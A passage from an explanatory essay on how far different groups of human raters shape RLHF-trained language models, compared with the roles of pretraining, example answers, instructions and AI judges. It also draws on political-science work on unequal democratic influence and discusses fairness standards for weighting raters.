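The scores don't show which group's feedback produced the better model, because they reflect GPT-4o-mini's standards. A model trained on Black raters' feedback might be more emotionally aware by those raters' standards but less so by GPT-4o-mini's.

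The researchers also asked the trained models general-knowledge questions unrelated to the ratings. Scores for the liberal-trained and conservative-trained versions of the same model differed by up to 2.8 percentage points, but neither version was consistently ahead, and the average difference across the seven models was only about 0.1 points. A consistent difference across all seven models is therefore more convincing than a difference in one, which could easily be an accident of training.

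But all seven models learned from the same sets of ratings, so averaging over the models can't remove chance differences between those sets. Each participant saw a random five of 1,761 answers. The 138 Black participants could have supplied at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness, and with the same number from White participants, only about a third of the answers rated by one group would also have been rated by the other. Part of the 0.046 difference could therefore come from which answers each group happened to see, or from which people happened to sign up. Ali and colleagues report neither repeated training runs with different seeds nor a comparison with random groups, which would have shown how large such chance differences are.

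### The effect of technical choices

The same experiment tested several ways of using the toxicity ratings. The table shows how much each one reduced toxicity compared with the models before this training.

| Ratings used | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All ratings, five-point scale | 0.242 |
| All ratings, three-point scale | 0.225 |
| All except neutral ratings, two-point scale | 0.198 |
| Average rating of each answer | 0.229 |
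| Majority's rating of each answer | 0.158 |
| One rater's rating of each answer | 0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

Using a five-point scale instead of a two-point one made a difference of 0.044, slightly more than the 0.035 between women's and men's feedback. Using all ratings instead of the majority's made a difference of 0.084, more than twice as much as the raters' sex. The training algorithm made an even larger difference. When the researchers trained on toxicity and emotional awareness together, direct preference optimization reduced toxicity by 0.159, while group relative policy optimization reduced it by 0.020.

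Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information and that majority voting suppresses minority perspectives. Their evidence is weaker than it looks, because the methods used different amounts of data. Keeping every rating gave 5,475 labels, while majority voting gave 1,761, one per answer. Requiring full agreement left only roughly 260, because raters agreed completely on about 15 percent of answers, so the poor result in the last row isn't surprising.

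The number of labels can't be the whole explanation, since averaging also gave one label per answer and worked almost as well as keeping every label. But each answer had only about three raters on average, choosing among five options, so there was often no majority. The researchers broke ties at random, which would make a "majority" label little better than one rater's opinion, and it performed that way. The experiment also measured toxicity rather than whether the trained model still reflected what a minority wanted.

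A developer could reasonably infer that how it handles ratings may change a model as much as whom it chooses as raters. The experiment can't show whether better handling gives a particular group more influence, because the researchers didn't remove that group under each method and compare the effects.

### From neutral conversations to unrelated opinions

Raters might also pass on opinions that never came up in the rating task. Researchers at Stanford tested this using PRISM comparisons made by people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico. They kept only conversations where participants could discuss anything, excluding those meant to be about values or controversies. They trained a separate copy of a very small model, with half a billion parameters, on about 600 comparisons from each country, then compared each copy's answers to international survey questions with public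 opinion in all four countries.

The models showed no reliable sign of having picked up their raters' national opinions. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, all four models scored about 0.74 with American and British opinion and between 0.70 and 0.72 with Chilean and Mexican opinion. The American and British models matched their own country about 0.02 better than the average of the other three countries, the Chilean model did 0.03 worse, and the Mexican model 0.02 worse. None of these differences was distinguishable from zero. Four identical models would have produced nearly the same pattern, because all of them were closer to American and British opinion. The British model matched Chilean opinion slightly better than the Chilean model did.

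The results for writing style were almost as weak. Three of 22 features differed reliably between the American- and British-trained models, compared with about one expected by chance. The American-trained model used more colons and slightly more varied vocabulary, and the British-trained model used more question marks. A classifier that used all 22 features to guess which model had written an answer was right 53 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for always guessing the American-trained model.

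This is only weak evidence that such transfer doesn't happen, because the raters in each country wrote their own prompts, the model was tiny, and there were few comparisons per country. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (2024) suggests another reason for the null result. In its tests, when opinions about countries didn't come up in preference training, the model kept the opinions it started with.

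Training on one subject can change a model's opinions about another, though not always because of the preferences in the data. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained one model to prefer sports teams from the US coasts and another to prefer Southern teams. Both ended up with political beliefs very different from the starting model's. But the two usually gave similar answers, with no clear liberal or conservative lean, so the change probably came from something common to both rounds of training. Testing only the Southern version could have made it seem that preferring Southern teams had led the model to adopt Southern politics.

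In an experiment described in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026), a neutral model writes sequences of numbers, and an AI judge instructed to love a particular animal chooses between them. Researchers train the neutral model on these choices and test whether it comes to love the same animal. In the control condition, a judge without the instruction makes the choices. An experiment with human raters could use a random group of raters as the control.

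### Feedback from Democrats and Republicans

The effects of feedback are much easier to detect when the feedback is about politics. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of identical models on the same 500 political questions and the same candidate answers. One model in each pair received feedback from simulated raters who were 90 percent Democrats and 10 percent Republicans, and the other received feedback from raters in the reverse proportions.

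The two copies of a small Qwen model chose different answers 41 percent of the time on 160 new questions that divide the parties. The figure was 21 percent for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and 12 percent for a Mistral model. The researchers trained each pair five times, and in every run the copy with more Democratic feedback gave answers that were, on average, more popular with Democrats. For any one pair, the chance of all five runs going this way by luck is 1 in 32.

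The Qwen copies still differed on subjects missing from their training. When the researchers left out an entire area, such as economic policy, the copies disagreed on 34 to 40 percent of questions about it, depending on the prompt format. In the other two models, the political direction of the differences varied more from subject to subject.

These simulated raters agreed with each other far more than real ones do. A simulated Democrat always preferred the candidate answer most popular among Democrats in Pew's polls. Even if Democrats had split 55 to 45 on a question, every simulated Democrat would have chosen the majority's answer. The researchers call the experiment a stress test and don't present it as an estimate of what happens in commercial models.

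They also acknowledge that they didn't train two copies on the same mixture of raters, so they can't say how much of the 12 to 41 percent is due to chance. A side experiment with an even smaller Qwen model gives a rough idea. In it, they gradually replaced each copy's partisan feedback with feedback from the general population.

| Feedback from the general population | Questions on which the two copies differed |
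|---|---|
| None | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| All | 3.8% |

Both copies in the last row learned from the same population, so their difference on around 4 percent of questions is probably due to chance. The steady decline is good evidence that the makeup of the feedback caused the rest of the difference, although the researchers ran each condition only once. Training strength also mattered. In a separate test with weaker training, copies of the larger Qwen model and the Mistral model differed on only 3 to 4 percent of questions.

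Equal amounts of feedback also don't have equal effects. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, trained four small models to answer like members of 13 American groups. For each trait, such as party or sex, every group had the same questions and the same number of comparisons. The researchers built these comparisons from each group's most common answers in Pew polls, then checked how often each model preferred the group's most common answer to a new question.

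All 13 groups gained, but the gap between the best- and worst-served group widened for every trait. Democrats started ahead of Republicans and gained more, which roughly doubled the gap. Women started behind men, gained about three times as much and overtook them. The changes in the gaps were statistically clear for party, sex and marital status but not for education or income. On questions where groups' most common answers differed, training raised a model's match with its own group from 29 to 41 percent, while its match with other groups fell slightly. The models had therefore learned something specific to each group, not just which answers are popular.

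In what looks like the opposite result, *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) reports that training on right-wing views changed models more than training on left-wing views, because the models already leaned left. The two studies used different data, and this one measured how far a model moved, while the previous one measured how often a model matched a group. In both, a group's effect seems to depend on where the model started as well as on how much feedback the group gave.

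Zhao and colleagues trained each version only once, and they caution that unequal gains aren't necessarily unfair. Groups may differ in how much their members agree, or in how far their opinions are from the starting model's answers. To separate these causes, they suggest dividing survey respondents at random into pseudo-groups and training on those too, as a control.

### Tracing a score to individual raters

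Retraining a model once for each rater, with that rater's data left out, would take a great deal of computation. Influence functions estimate the effect of a single piece of training data without retraining. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) applies them to reward models, and the career prompt from the beginning shows roughly how they work.

With 60 choices of answer A and 40 of B, each choice of A widens the reward gap with a pull of 0.4, and each choice of B narrows it with a pull of 0.6. Dividing a choice's pull by the gap's overall resistance to change, which is 100 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 24, estimates the effect of removing that choice. Removing one choice of A should narrow the gap by 0.4/24, or about 0.017, and removing one choice of B should widen it by 0.6/24, or 0.025. Recalculating the gap exactly gives almost the same results.

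A developer that knows who made each comparison can add up these estimates for each rater, then average the totals across a group. In this example, someone in the minority has 1.5 times as much influence on the reward gap as someone in the majority. But the estimates work only for small changes. Added together, they predict that removing all 40 people who chose B would widen the gap by 1, when it would actually grow without limit. To measure the influence of a large group, a developer still has to retrain.

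The result also depends on what the developer measures. Influence functions estimate the effect on a chosen set of test comparisons, so the same rater could look important on a test of brevity and unimportant on a test of religious questions. The reward model is also only part of the process. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) calculates influence on the reward model's scores for the language model's answers, because reinforcement learning prevents researchers from tracing the language model's behavior directly to single comparisons. Strong optimization can magnify or hide this influence, as it did for the 20 raters in group B.

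Another approach is to train a separate reward model for each rater. *TIGER* (2026) does this for five raters of research ideas: two PhD researchers, who rated 2,000 ideas each, and three AI models. It tests whether each rater's reward model predicts that rater's ranking of new ideas better than the other raters' reward models do. This can show whether raters have distinct tastes that a network can learn, but not how much each taste would count in a single reward model trained on all their choices.

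### Measuring influence in a deployed model

None of these experiments measures how much each rater influences a model that the public uses. The table compares the main experiments with the design described earlier.

| Experiment | Real people rated the answers | Same prompts and answers for each group | Repeated runs or draws | Comparison with random groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues (no training) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
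| Ali and colleagues | Yes | Partly | No, but seven models | No |
| Four countries | Yes | No | No | No |
| Törnberg and colleagues | No | Yes | Five runs | Only a rough equivalent, in a smaller model |
| Zhao and colleagues | No | Yes | No, but four models | No |

OpenAI came closer with InstructGPT when it tested reward models on contractors whose choices it had left out of training. But it measured only how well the reward models predicted those contractors' choices, not how the chatbot would have behaved if it had been trained without them.

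To measure group B's influence, a developer could train its model once with all comparisons, once without B's, and 19 times without those of a random set of other raters, drawn anew each time. Each random set should contain as many raters as B and match B's number of comparisons and mix of subjects. If B had no distinctive effect, there would be a 1 in 20 chance that removing B would change the model more than any of the random removals. With three seeds for each version, this would take 63 training runs. The developer could start with reward models, which take less compute to train, but to learn how users would be affected, it would also have to train the language model.

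The developer could then measure how much the model's answers change across a mix of contested and uncontested prompts, and divide that change by the number of raters in B. The developer should also reverse B's choices and train again, because removing B can't reveal its influence on prompts where the other raters agree with B.

Törnberg and colleagues write that direct evidence from deployed systems is needed to establish how common and how large such effects are. Only developers have the necessary data, and anonymous surveys like those of OpenAI's and Anthropic's early raters can't link comparisons to groups.

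## Influence of developers, pretraining and AI judges

An experiment that replaces one group of raters with another has to keep the starting model, prompts, candidate answers and instructions the same, so it can't measure their effects. The developer chose all of these, and they may matter more than the raters. Similarly, researchers could measure perfectly whether Congress listens more to the affluent than to the poor and still miss a lobby or a billionaire with more influence than either group.

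### Lobbies, billionaires and the agenda

Gilens and Page (2014), in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, tried to account for lobbies. They started with the groups on *Fortune* magazine's lists of the most powerful lobbies and added ten industries that spent heavily on lobbying. For each of Gilens's 1,779 proposed policies, they recorded which groups were for or against it, counted mild positions as half, and calculated

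alignment = ln(groups in favor + 1) − ln(groups opposed + 1)

Because of the logarithms, each additional group adds less to the score than the one before. A second supporter raises the score by 0.41, while an eleventh raises it by 0.09.

When ordinary and affluent citizens were both evenly split, a proposal had a 16 percent chance of adoption if five groups strongly opposed it and none supported it, and a 47 percent chance if the five groups strongly favored it. Business groups had a larger combined effect than mass-membership groups such as unions and the AARP (coefficients of 0.43 and 0.24) because about twice as many business groups took part in a typical dispute. The average business group had about as much influence as the average membership group. Similarly, a large group of raters can outweigh a small one even if every rater counts equally.

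Enns repeated Gilens and Page's analysis with a single measure of public opinion in place of separate measures for the middle class and the affluent. The effects of the public and of business groups were too close to distinguish statistically, and the effect of membership groups was less than half that of business groups. When Enns corrected for measurement error, the public's coefficient was almost twice that of business groups. Business groups matter in both analyses, but the results for ordinary citizens differ because Gilens and Page tried to separate the middle class from the affluent, which the data can't do reliably.

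Gilens and Page's "economic elites" are people at the 90th income percentile, the same group Gilens called affluent, so neither analysis measures the very rich. Enns points out that two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, could together earn that much, and that some political networks of the very rich expect annual donations larger than such a family's income.

Gilens and Page defend the measure with a 2011 survey that asked 13 questions about policy. The preferences of the top 2 percent of earners correlated at 0.91 with those of the top 10 percent and at 0.69 with those of the average respondent. This is weaker support than it seems, because the top 10 percent includes the top 2 percent, and even the top 2 percent are mostly not billionaires. Enns reports that Gilens and Page later wrote that they suspected multimillionaires and billionaires of having much of the influence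 they had detected.

Public opinion, affluent opinion and interest groups together explained only about 7 percent of the variation in which proposals the government adopted. Poor measurement and unmeasured influences may each account for some of the rest.

One of these is agenda-setting, the power to decide which proposals get considered. Gilens's data captures some of it, since a popular proposal that Congress never discusses counts as a failure. But the data doesn't show whether Congress ignored a proposal or considered and rejected it, and it leaves out anything pollsters didn't ask about. Raters have even less control over the agenda than voters do, because they usually choose between answers a model has written, under instructions the developer has set.

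### The model before any ratings

A reward model starts as a copy of a language model, so it may already favor some answers before it learns from any comparisons. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They had each model score one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

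In earlier work, a reward model based on Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and one based on Llama gave them to versions of "Freedom", even though the same developer had trained both on the same comparisons. The new study found the same pattern more widely. Reward models based on Gemma tended to give higher scores to words about relationships, and those based on Llama to words about individual achievement and independence. On average, the ten highest-scoring words for Gemma included five about relationships and none about individual goals. For Llama, they included 3.7 about relationships and 2.3 about individual goals.

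The researchers found the same difference in the language models themselves, including versions trained only to predict text. They also calculated what reward would turn a Gemma model into a Llama model, using the idea behind direct preference optimization that a change in a model's probabilities implies a reward. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairs of models they compared.

To test whether comparisons could erase the difference, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from small versions of Gemma and Llama, with identical data and settings. In a run with about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed about the same, without closing. The comparisons also raised the scores that the Gemma-based model gave to words such as "choice" and that the Llama-based model gave to words such as "families".

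With a second dataset, the researchers varied the number of comparisons from 13,000 to 106,000. More data reduced the gap between Gemma and Llama, and roughly 100,000 comparisons largely removed it. A third starting model, Alibaba's Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000. Large developers may have enough data to overcome a difference like the one between Gemma and Llama, since Meta used more than a million comparisons for Llama 2. But the researchers tested only two kinds of values, and removing many differences at once might take more data.

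Google and Meta had already trained the small starting models further after pretraining, so some of what the reward models inherited may have come from that stage. One-word answers are also a narrow test of a reward model that normally scores whole paragraphs.

The starting model can affect the result twice, because it shapes both the reward model and the language model that developers train on the reward. Suppose a language model is initially four times as likely to praise freedom as love. With k = 1, a reward model that reflects only the raters' choices will make the two answers equally likely if 80 percent of raters prefer love. If the reward model has also inherited half a point in favor of freedom, 87 percent of raters must prefer love. No number of raters can make the trained model give an answer that the starting model never gives, because the formula multiplies the answer's starting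 probability, which is zero.

### Example answers

Between pretraining and the comparisons, developers train the model to imitate example answers. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked how models' opinions changed during each stage after pretraining. They asked small Llama and Qwen models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, at many points in training. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92 percent.

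The choice of example answers had a large effect. The WildChat dataset contains real users' conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and about 72 percent of its relevant answers were neutral. The Alpaca dataset consists of machine-written tasks and answers, and 67 percent of its relevant answers were supportive. When the researchers trained the smallest Llama model on WildChat, the probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training the same model on Alpaca barely changed that probability but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 15 points.

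Neither dataset was meant to teach opinions. WildChat's neutral answers probably reflect how OpenAI trained GPT-3.5, which may include the choices of OpenAI's raters. A developer that trains on another model's answers can therefore pass on the preferences of the people who trained that model.

The researchers then trained the models on comparisons from two popular datasets, Anthropic's from 2022 and UltraFeedback, in which an AI model did the judging. They conclude that this stage changed the models' opinions little or not at all, but their figures are less clear-cut. On climate change, training on UltraFeedback raised the probability of a supportive answer by 1 to 27 points, depending on the algorithm. The largest increase is bigger than Alpaca's effect on opinions about immigration.

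Bhatia and colleagues suggest that comparisons often have little effect because the two answers usually express similar opinions and differ mainly in style. To test this, they had a language model write one supportive and one opposed answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They then made two versions of the data, always marking the supportive answer as preferred in one and the opposed answer in the other.

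Reversing every choice at once is an unusually strong test of influence. With a reward model and a penalty for drifting from the starting model, it changed the smallest Llama model's support for immigration by only about two points. With direct preference optimization, the probability of support rose by 53 points when the supportive answer always won, and the model moved partway toward opposition when that answer always lost. A weaker penalty also let the reward-trained model move further. The same unanimous choices can therefore have almost no influence or a great deal, depending on the algorithm and settings the developer picks.

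There is some evidence that example answers matter in commercial models too. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) reports that pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then trained only on Google's example answers, scored much like the finished models on tests of refusals, ethical dilemmas and cheating at programming tasks. They also behaved similarly on 50,000 real user prompts.

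The researchers did not expect this result, and they caution that it may not hold for other companies' models or future versions of Gemini. They tested safety but not style or contested opinions, where raters are most likely to disagree. The result also does not rule out an indirect effect of ratings, since models trained on people's choices may have written or selected some of the example answers.

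### Instructions and interfaces

Developers also influence the comparisons by choosing which raters to keep and by telling them what "better" means.

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, compare raters to court judges, who have to apply broad principles to particular cases. Suppose a model should be accurate, refer people to experts and avoid making them anxious, and a user says they feel tired and have trouble concentrating. A rater who puts accuracy first may choose an answer that mentions depression, diabetes and brain tumors. One who mainly wants to avoid anxiety may prefer an answer that tells the user to relax and get some sleep. Both are following the instructions, which leave them discretion, or room to decide such cases for themselves.

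Raters have to use their own judgment when principles conflict or none settles the question. The researchers measured this discretion in Anthropic's 2022 comparisons and in a second safety dataset by checking which answer each principle favored. They conclude that raters had too much discretion and often used it arbitrarily. They also found that reward models could learn to weigh principles much as the raters had, but that language models trained with those reward models didn't always do the same. Some of the raters' influence may therefore be lost before it reaches users.

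More detailed instructions would give raters less discretion, but would also shift influence from raters to whoever writes the instructions. If an experiment then found no difference between two groups of raters, the result might show only how well the instructions worked.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested whether developers can change people's choices without changing what they want. Participants learned the rules of a simple driving game, in which players lose a point for each move, gain one for each coin and gain 50 for reaching the goal. They then compared pairs of short routes. A route can be judged by the points collected or by how close the driver came to making the best possible decisions. The two measures can favor different routes, for example if one driver picks up a coin while heading away from the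 goal and another heads straight for the goal.

In the first experiment, some participants saw each route's points and others saw a measure of how far its decisions fell short of the best ones. Nobody told them to use these numbers, but their choices moved toward whichever standard they saw. In the second, the researchers taught people to apply one of the standards, and their choices also moved toward it, although each condition had only ten people. When these people moved on to a different game, only those who had learned to count points kept applying their standard. The other standard was harder to calculate, and the researchers suspect that participants were tired. Changing only the wording of the question had weaker effects, which were significant only in some settings.

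All participants had learned the same goals, so the differences came from the training and the interface. But the experiment used a game with known scores, and the two standards it compared mostly coincide when a rater judges a single chatbot answer, so it doesn't show how much a new interface would change ordinary ratings. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite studies in which people changed their choices because they knew an AI system would learn from them, sometimes overriding their own judgment to teach it a norm they approved of.

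### Written rules and AI judges

Developers can also replace most of the raters with a language model. In Constitutional AI, a method introduced by Anthropic, people write a list of principles. The model first criticizes and rewrites its own answers to follow these principles, and the rewritten answers become examples to imitate. It then compares pairs of answers according to the principles, and these judgments replace human comparisons in training.

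In a description quoted by Buyl and colleagues, Anthropic said that the model used one principle at a time and did "not look at every principle every time". The principles therefore work somewhat like a pool of raters. Suppose a constitution has ten principles, of which six favor a cautious answer and four favor a blunt one. A judge that follows one principle at random will choose the cautious answer 60 percent of the time. If the company then adds a reworded version of each of the four principles that favor bluntness, the judge will choose the blunt answer 57 percent of the time, although the constitution contains no new ideas. An author could change the balance this way without noticing.

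The AI judge also has discretion, because it must interpret the principles in each case. Buyl and colleagues found that GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all now outdated, often weighed principles differently from human raters. The judge's tendencies come from its pretraining and from the example answers and any ratings used to train it. Human raters can therefore have some influence even on a model that learns only from AI judgments, but that influence is hard to trace.

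Halpern and colleagues point out that a constitution doesn't avoid the problem of combining people's preferences. Somebody still has to decide which principles to include and what to do when they conflict. The leading companies mostly make these decisions themselves. Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude, and OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave.

Both companies have asked the public for advice. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for an AI constitution. Roughly half of the ideas in the resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own, and the public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and accessibility. Anthropic trained one model on each constitution. The model trained on the public's version showed less social bias on a standard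 test, but the two were about equally capable and their answers reflected similar political opinions.

In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave and compared their views with its Model Spec. OpenAI reported that participants mostly agreed with the document, and it revised some passages where they didn't. Their role was advisory, since OpenAI decided which disagreements to act on.

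### What is left for raters to decide

Raters have the most influence when the answers they compare differ in ways they care about. Earlier stages of training can make such differences rare. Suppose a model has learned from example answers to be neutral about immigration 80 percent of the time, supportive 15 percent and opposed 5 percent. If it writes two answers independently, only 1.5 percent of pairs will contain one supportive answer and one opposed answer. If all three kinds were equally common, 22 percent would. In the first case, even raters with strong and conflicting opinions about immigration would almost never get to choose between the two sides.

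Developers can give raters a wider choice by asking the model for more varied answers, as Community Alignment did. When the answers differ clearly, comparisons can have a large effect, as they did with the reversed LMArena votes about refusals and the simulated feedback from Democrats and Republicans. These results suggest that comparisons affect whatever differs between the two answers, not only style, provided the developer trains on them strongly enough.

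Nobody has measured the influence of raters and of earlier training on the same scale in a commercial model. Christian and colleagues varied the starting model and the amount of data but not the raters. Bhatia and colleagues used artificial choices to test the effect of reversing comparisons. A developer could combine the two approaches by training models from two starting points, with two sets of example answers and two groups of raters. Training each of the eight combinations with three random seeds would take 24 runs.

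The results might not give a single figure for the raters' share. For example, replacing the raters could change 20 percent of answers after training on one set of examples and 2 percent after another, because the second set left the raters with nothing important to choose between. In that case, the developer's choice of examples would determine how much influence the raters have.

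## Whether rater groups should have equal influence

Suppose a developer ran all these experiments and found that one group of raters had ten times the per-rater influence of another. Many people would call that unfair, for reasons like these:

1. Rating an answer is a kind of vote on how the model should behave.
2. Everyone the model affects has an equal claim to a say in how it behaves.
3. So it is unfair for some raters to have more influence than others.

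The conclusion doesn't follow as it stands, because the second premise is about the people a model affects and the conclusion is about raters. OpenAI's 40 or so contractors were a tiny fraction of the people who would use its models. If they were voting on everyone's behalf, unequal influence among them could wrong the people whose representatives counted for less, but otherwise it might wrong nobody.

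### When a rating is a vote

Whether rater groups should have equal influence depends on which of the three roles Coyne distinguishes the raters play. If they only extend the developer's own judgment, the developer can overrule them. If they provide evidence, the developer should weigh it like any other information. A rating resembles a vote only if the rater has authority, because the developer then has a reason to act on it based on who the rater is, even if the developer thinks the rater is wrong.

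Coyne thinks raters have authority only if the developer agrees to be bound by their judgments. Since nobody elected the raters, Coyne thinks they must also be a random or representative sample of the public. Coyne argues that a developer can be bound even by people it hires and instructs, since governments also create independent agencies and then accept their decisions.

By this test, few raters have ever voted. The InstructGPT researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to "our preferences", meaning their own. Anthropic let its early workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, which Coyne interprets as asking for evidence. Neither company recruited a representative sample or promised to accept the result. Most of the people affected had no say at all. That is a larger problem than some raters counting for more than others, and giving contractors equal influence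 would not have solved it.

Companies can also overstate raters' power. Coyne warns that if a developer advertises its raters' independent judgment but keeps control of the outcome, the raters may appear to share responsibility for harms that are still the developer's responsibility.

### A dose, a tone and a care home

The right role also depends on the prompt. Coyne recommends separate rating procedures for different kinds of question.

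When a user asks for the correct dose of a medicine, raters' choices are only evidence of which answer is correct, so giving all raters equal influence would be a mistake. Suppose a pharmacist picks the correct answer 95 percent of the time, a layperson does so 60 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. The most accurate way to combine their choices is to weight each by the log odds of being right, which are ln(19), or 2.9, for the pharmacist and ln(1.5), or 0.4, for the layperson. The pharmacist should therefore count about seven times as much, which benefits laypeople who take the medicine.

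Coyne would mostly let the developer decide on the career prompt, where raters split between a brisk answer and a sympathetic one, because tone has no correct answer and the model is the developer's product. A company that wants a brisk chatbot can hire raters who like brisk answers without wronging anyone. This argument is convincing when users can easily switch to another model, but less so when a school or an employer has chosen the model for them.

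Suppose a man asks a model whether it would be wrong to move his mother into a care home against her wishes, and raters compare an answer that defers to the mother with one that leaves the decision to the family. The role raters should have depends on one's view of morality. If there is a moral fact to discover, ratings are evidence of it, and the developer needs raters with varied experience, including people who live in care homes, because outsiders may not foresee how a decision would harm residents. If the answer depends on a community's standards, the raters should represent that community.

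Coyne thinks ratings can't be evidence when reasonable people will always disagree and no standard settles the matter. In those cases, either the developer or the public decides. Coyne favors the public on political controversies because the answers affect everyone. The comparison with voting holds only if the public has the authority to decide how the care-home prompt is answered.

Separate procedures would cost more, and someone would still have to decide how much weight to give each when, for example, the most helpful answer is also the most offensive. Coyne leaves open how to settle such conflicts but suggests that the same three roles apply to that decision.

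### Getting what you want without influence

People with no say in the ratings might still have a claim to answers that suit them. If a model already gives them such answers because the raters happened to prefer the same ones, it is unclear whether they have grounds for complaint. Political scientists disagree about the same question in government.

*Economic Inequality and Political Responsiveness* reports that Gilens has called coincidental representation, in which ordinary citizens get the policies they want only because the affluent want them too, a "pale, counterfeit, simulacrum of democracy". The review also reports that Bartels would find unequal influence morally significant even if every group got the policies it preferred. In *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, Gilens (2015) describes ordinary citizens who get their way as "coincident beneficiaries rather than causes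 of the victory". One reason to agree is that such benefits are insecure, since people who depend on agreeing with the affluent lose out if the affluent change their minds, and can do little about it.

Enns puts more weight on policy results. The middle class and the affluent differed by more than 10 points on only 18 percent of the survey questions in Gilens's data. For those questions, Enns estimated each policy's chance of adoption if the government had followed the middle class as closely as Gilens thought it followed the affluent. About two-thirds of these estimates fell within the margin of error of the estimates based on affluent opinion. By this measure, following the middle class instead of the affluent would have clearly changed the chance of adoption for only about 6 percent of all policies.

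Gilens replied that policies strongly favored by the affluent were twice as likely to be adopted as those strongly favored by the middle class. Enns's *Reconsidering the Middle* answered that this comparison used only 5.1 percent of the data, and that equal success rates would have changed about 20 outcomes between 1981 and 2004. But a few outcomes can matter a great deal, and Gilens's examples of disagreement include the minimum wage.

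The two agree on more than this exchange suggests. Enns accepts that democracy by coincidence can be morally worrying, and he offers a bleak explanation for why income groups want such similar things. Political debate may hide who gains from a policy, so the people who would benefit most from government help don't ask for it. If so, a group's agreement with the powerful is poor evidence that the government serves that group well.

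Coincidental agreement also protects some groups much less than others. When Enns repeated the analysis for strong Democrats and strong Republicans, using surveys from 1999 to 2002, he found that following Democrats instead of Republicans would have clearly changed the chance of adoption for 55 percent of policies.

Gilens's case is weaker for paid raters than for citizens. A government makes laws that citizens must obey and claims to act in their name. A contractor in Manila who compares answers for an American company does neither, and no one in the Philippines chose that contractor to represent them. Sharing their nationality is at most descriptive representation. Any claim to influence belongs to users and others the model affects, and that claim is stronger when the model is harder to avoid. Switching to a competitor may not help much, since Wightman and colleagues found that models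 from different companies agreed with broadly the same groups.

Enns's case applies to models when rater groups want the same answers, but not when they only share priorities. He imagines that 72 percent of the middle class and 60 percent of the affluent want more school funding, while 52 percent of the middle class and 40 percent of the affluent want a higher minimum wage. Both groups put schools first, so a government with limited money and time will probably do the same, whichever group it follows. A model doesn't have to choose between prompts. If a user asks whether to raise the minimum wage, it has to respond, and most of the middle class would prefer a yes while most of the affluent would prefer a no.

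### Four standards

Even if the public should have authority over the care-home prompt, it still isn't clear what fair influence would be. Suppose people over 65 are 20 percent of the population but only 5 of 100 raters, and 90 percent of them prefer the answer that defers to the mother, compared with 30 percent of younger people. The table assumes that the model started out evenly divided and that k = 1, and it measures agreement as before.

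| Standard | How often the model defers to the mother | Agreement with younger people | Agreement with older people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal influence per rater | 33% | 0.97 | 0.43 |
| Influence in proportion to population | 42% | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| Same, but each older person counts three times | 56% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Highest possible floor for the worst-off group | 60% | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Giving each rater equal influence is fair to the people the developer hired, but it preserves any imbalance in who was hired. It is also the only one of the four options that doesn't require anyone to define groups.

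Proportional influence requires choosing a population. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) ask whose opinions a general model such as ChatGPT should match. They point out that a model matching any population would repeat its harmful opinions as often as people hold them. Even with proportional influence, a small group can lose on every prompt. Coyne notes that majority rule is easier to defend when people who lose one vote can expect to win others.

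Giving extra weight to the people most affected suits the care-home prompt, since older people may have to move. But the factor of three in the table is arbitrary, and a daughter who would give up her job to provide care if her parent stayed at home is affected too. Weighting the groups this way requires someone to decide whose stake is larger and by how much.

Setting a floor for the worst-off group spares the developer from choosing weights, but the result then depends on which groups the developer recognizes. Adding one more group, in which nobody wanted to defer to the mother, would lower the best compromise from 60 to 45 percent. The drop would be the same even if that group contained one person in a thousand.

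A developer could meet the first three standards by giving some comparisons more weight than others. *Jury learning*, a 2022 method that Coyne cites as an example of the authority role, goes further by predicting how each rater would judge an item and letting the developer choose which people or groups decide, and in what proportions. But correct weights aren't enough if strong optimization follows. At k = 5, the 42 percent in the second row would become 17 percent.

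### Training for the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a training method that prioritizes the rater group whose preferences the model satisfies least. The developer trains a separate reward model for each group. At every step of the language model's training, an algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward and trains the model to raise it.

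If the developer doesn't know the groups, another algorithm looks for them. It assigns each rater to whichever reward model best predicts that rater's choices, retrains each model on the choices of the raters assigned to it, and repeats. The developer must choose the number of groups in advance, and the groups the algorithm finds may not correspond to any trait such as age or religion.

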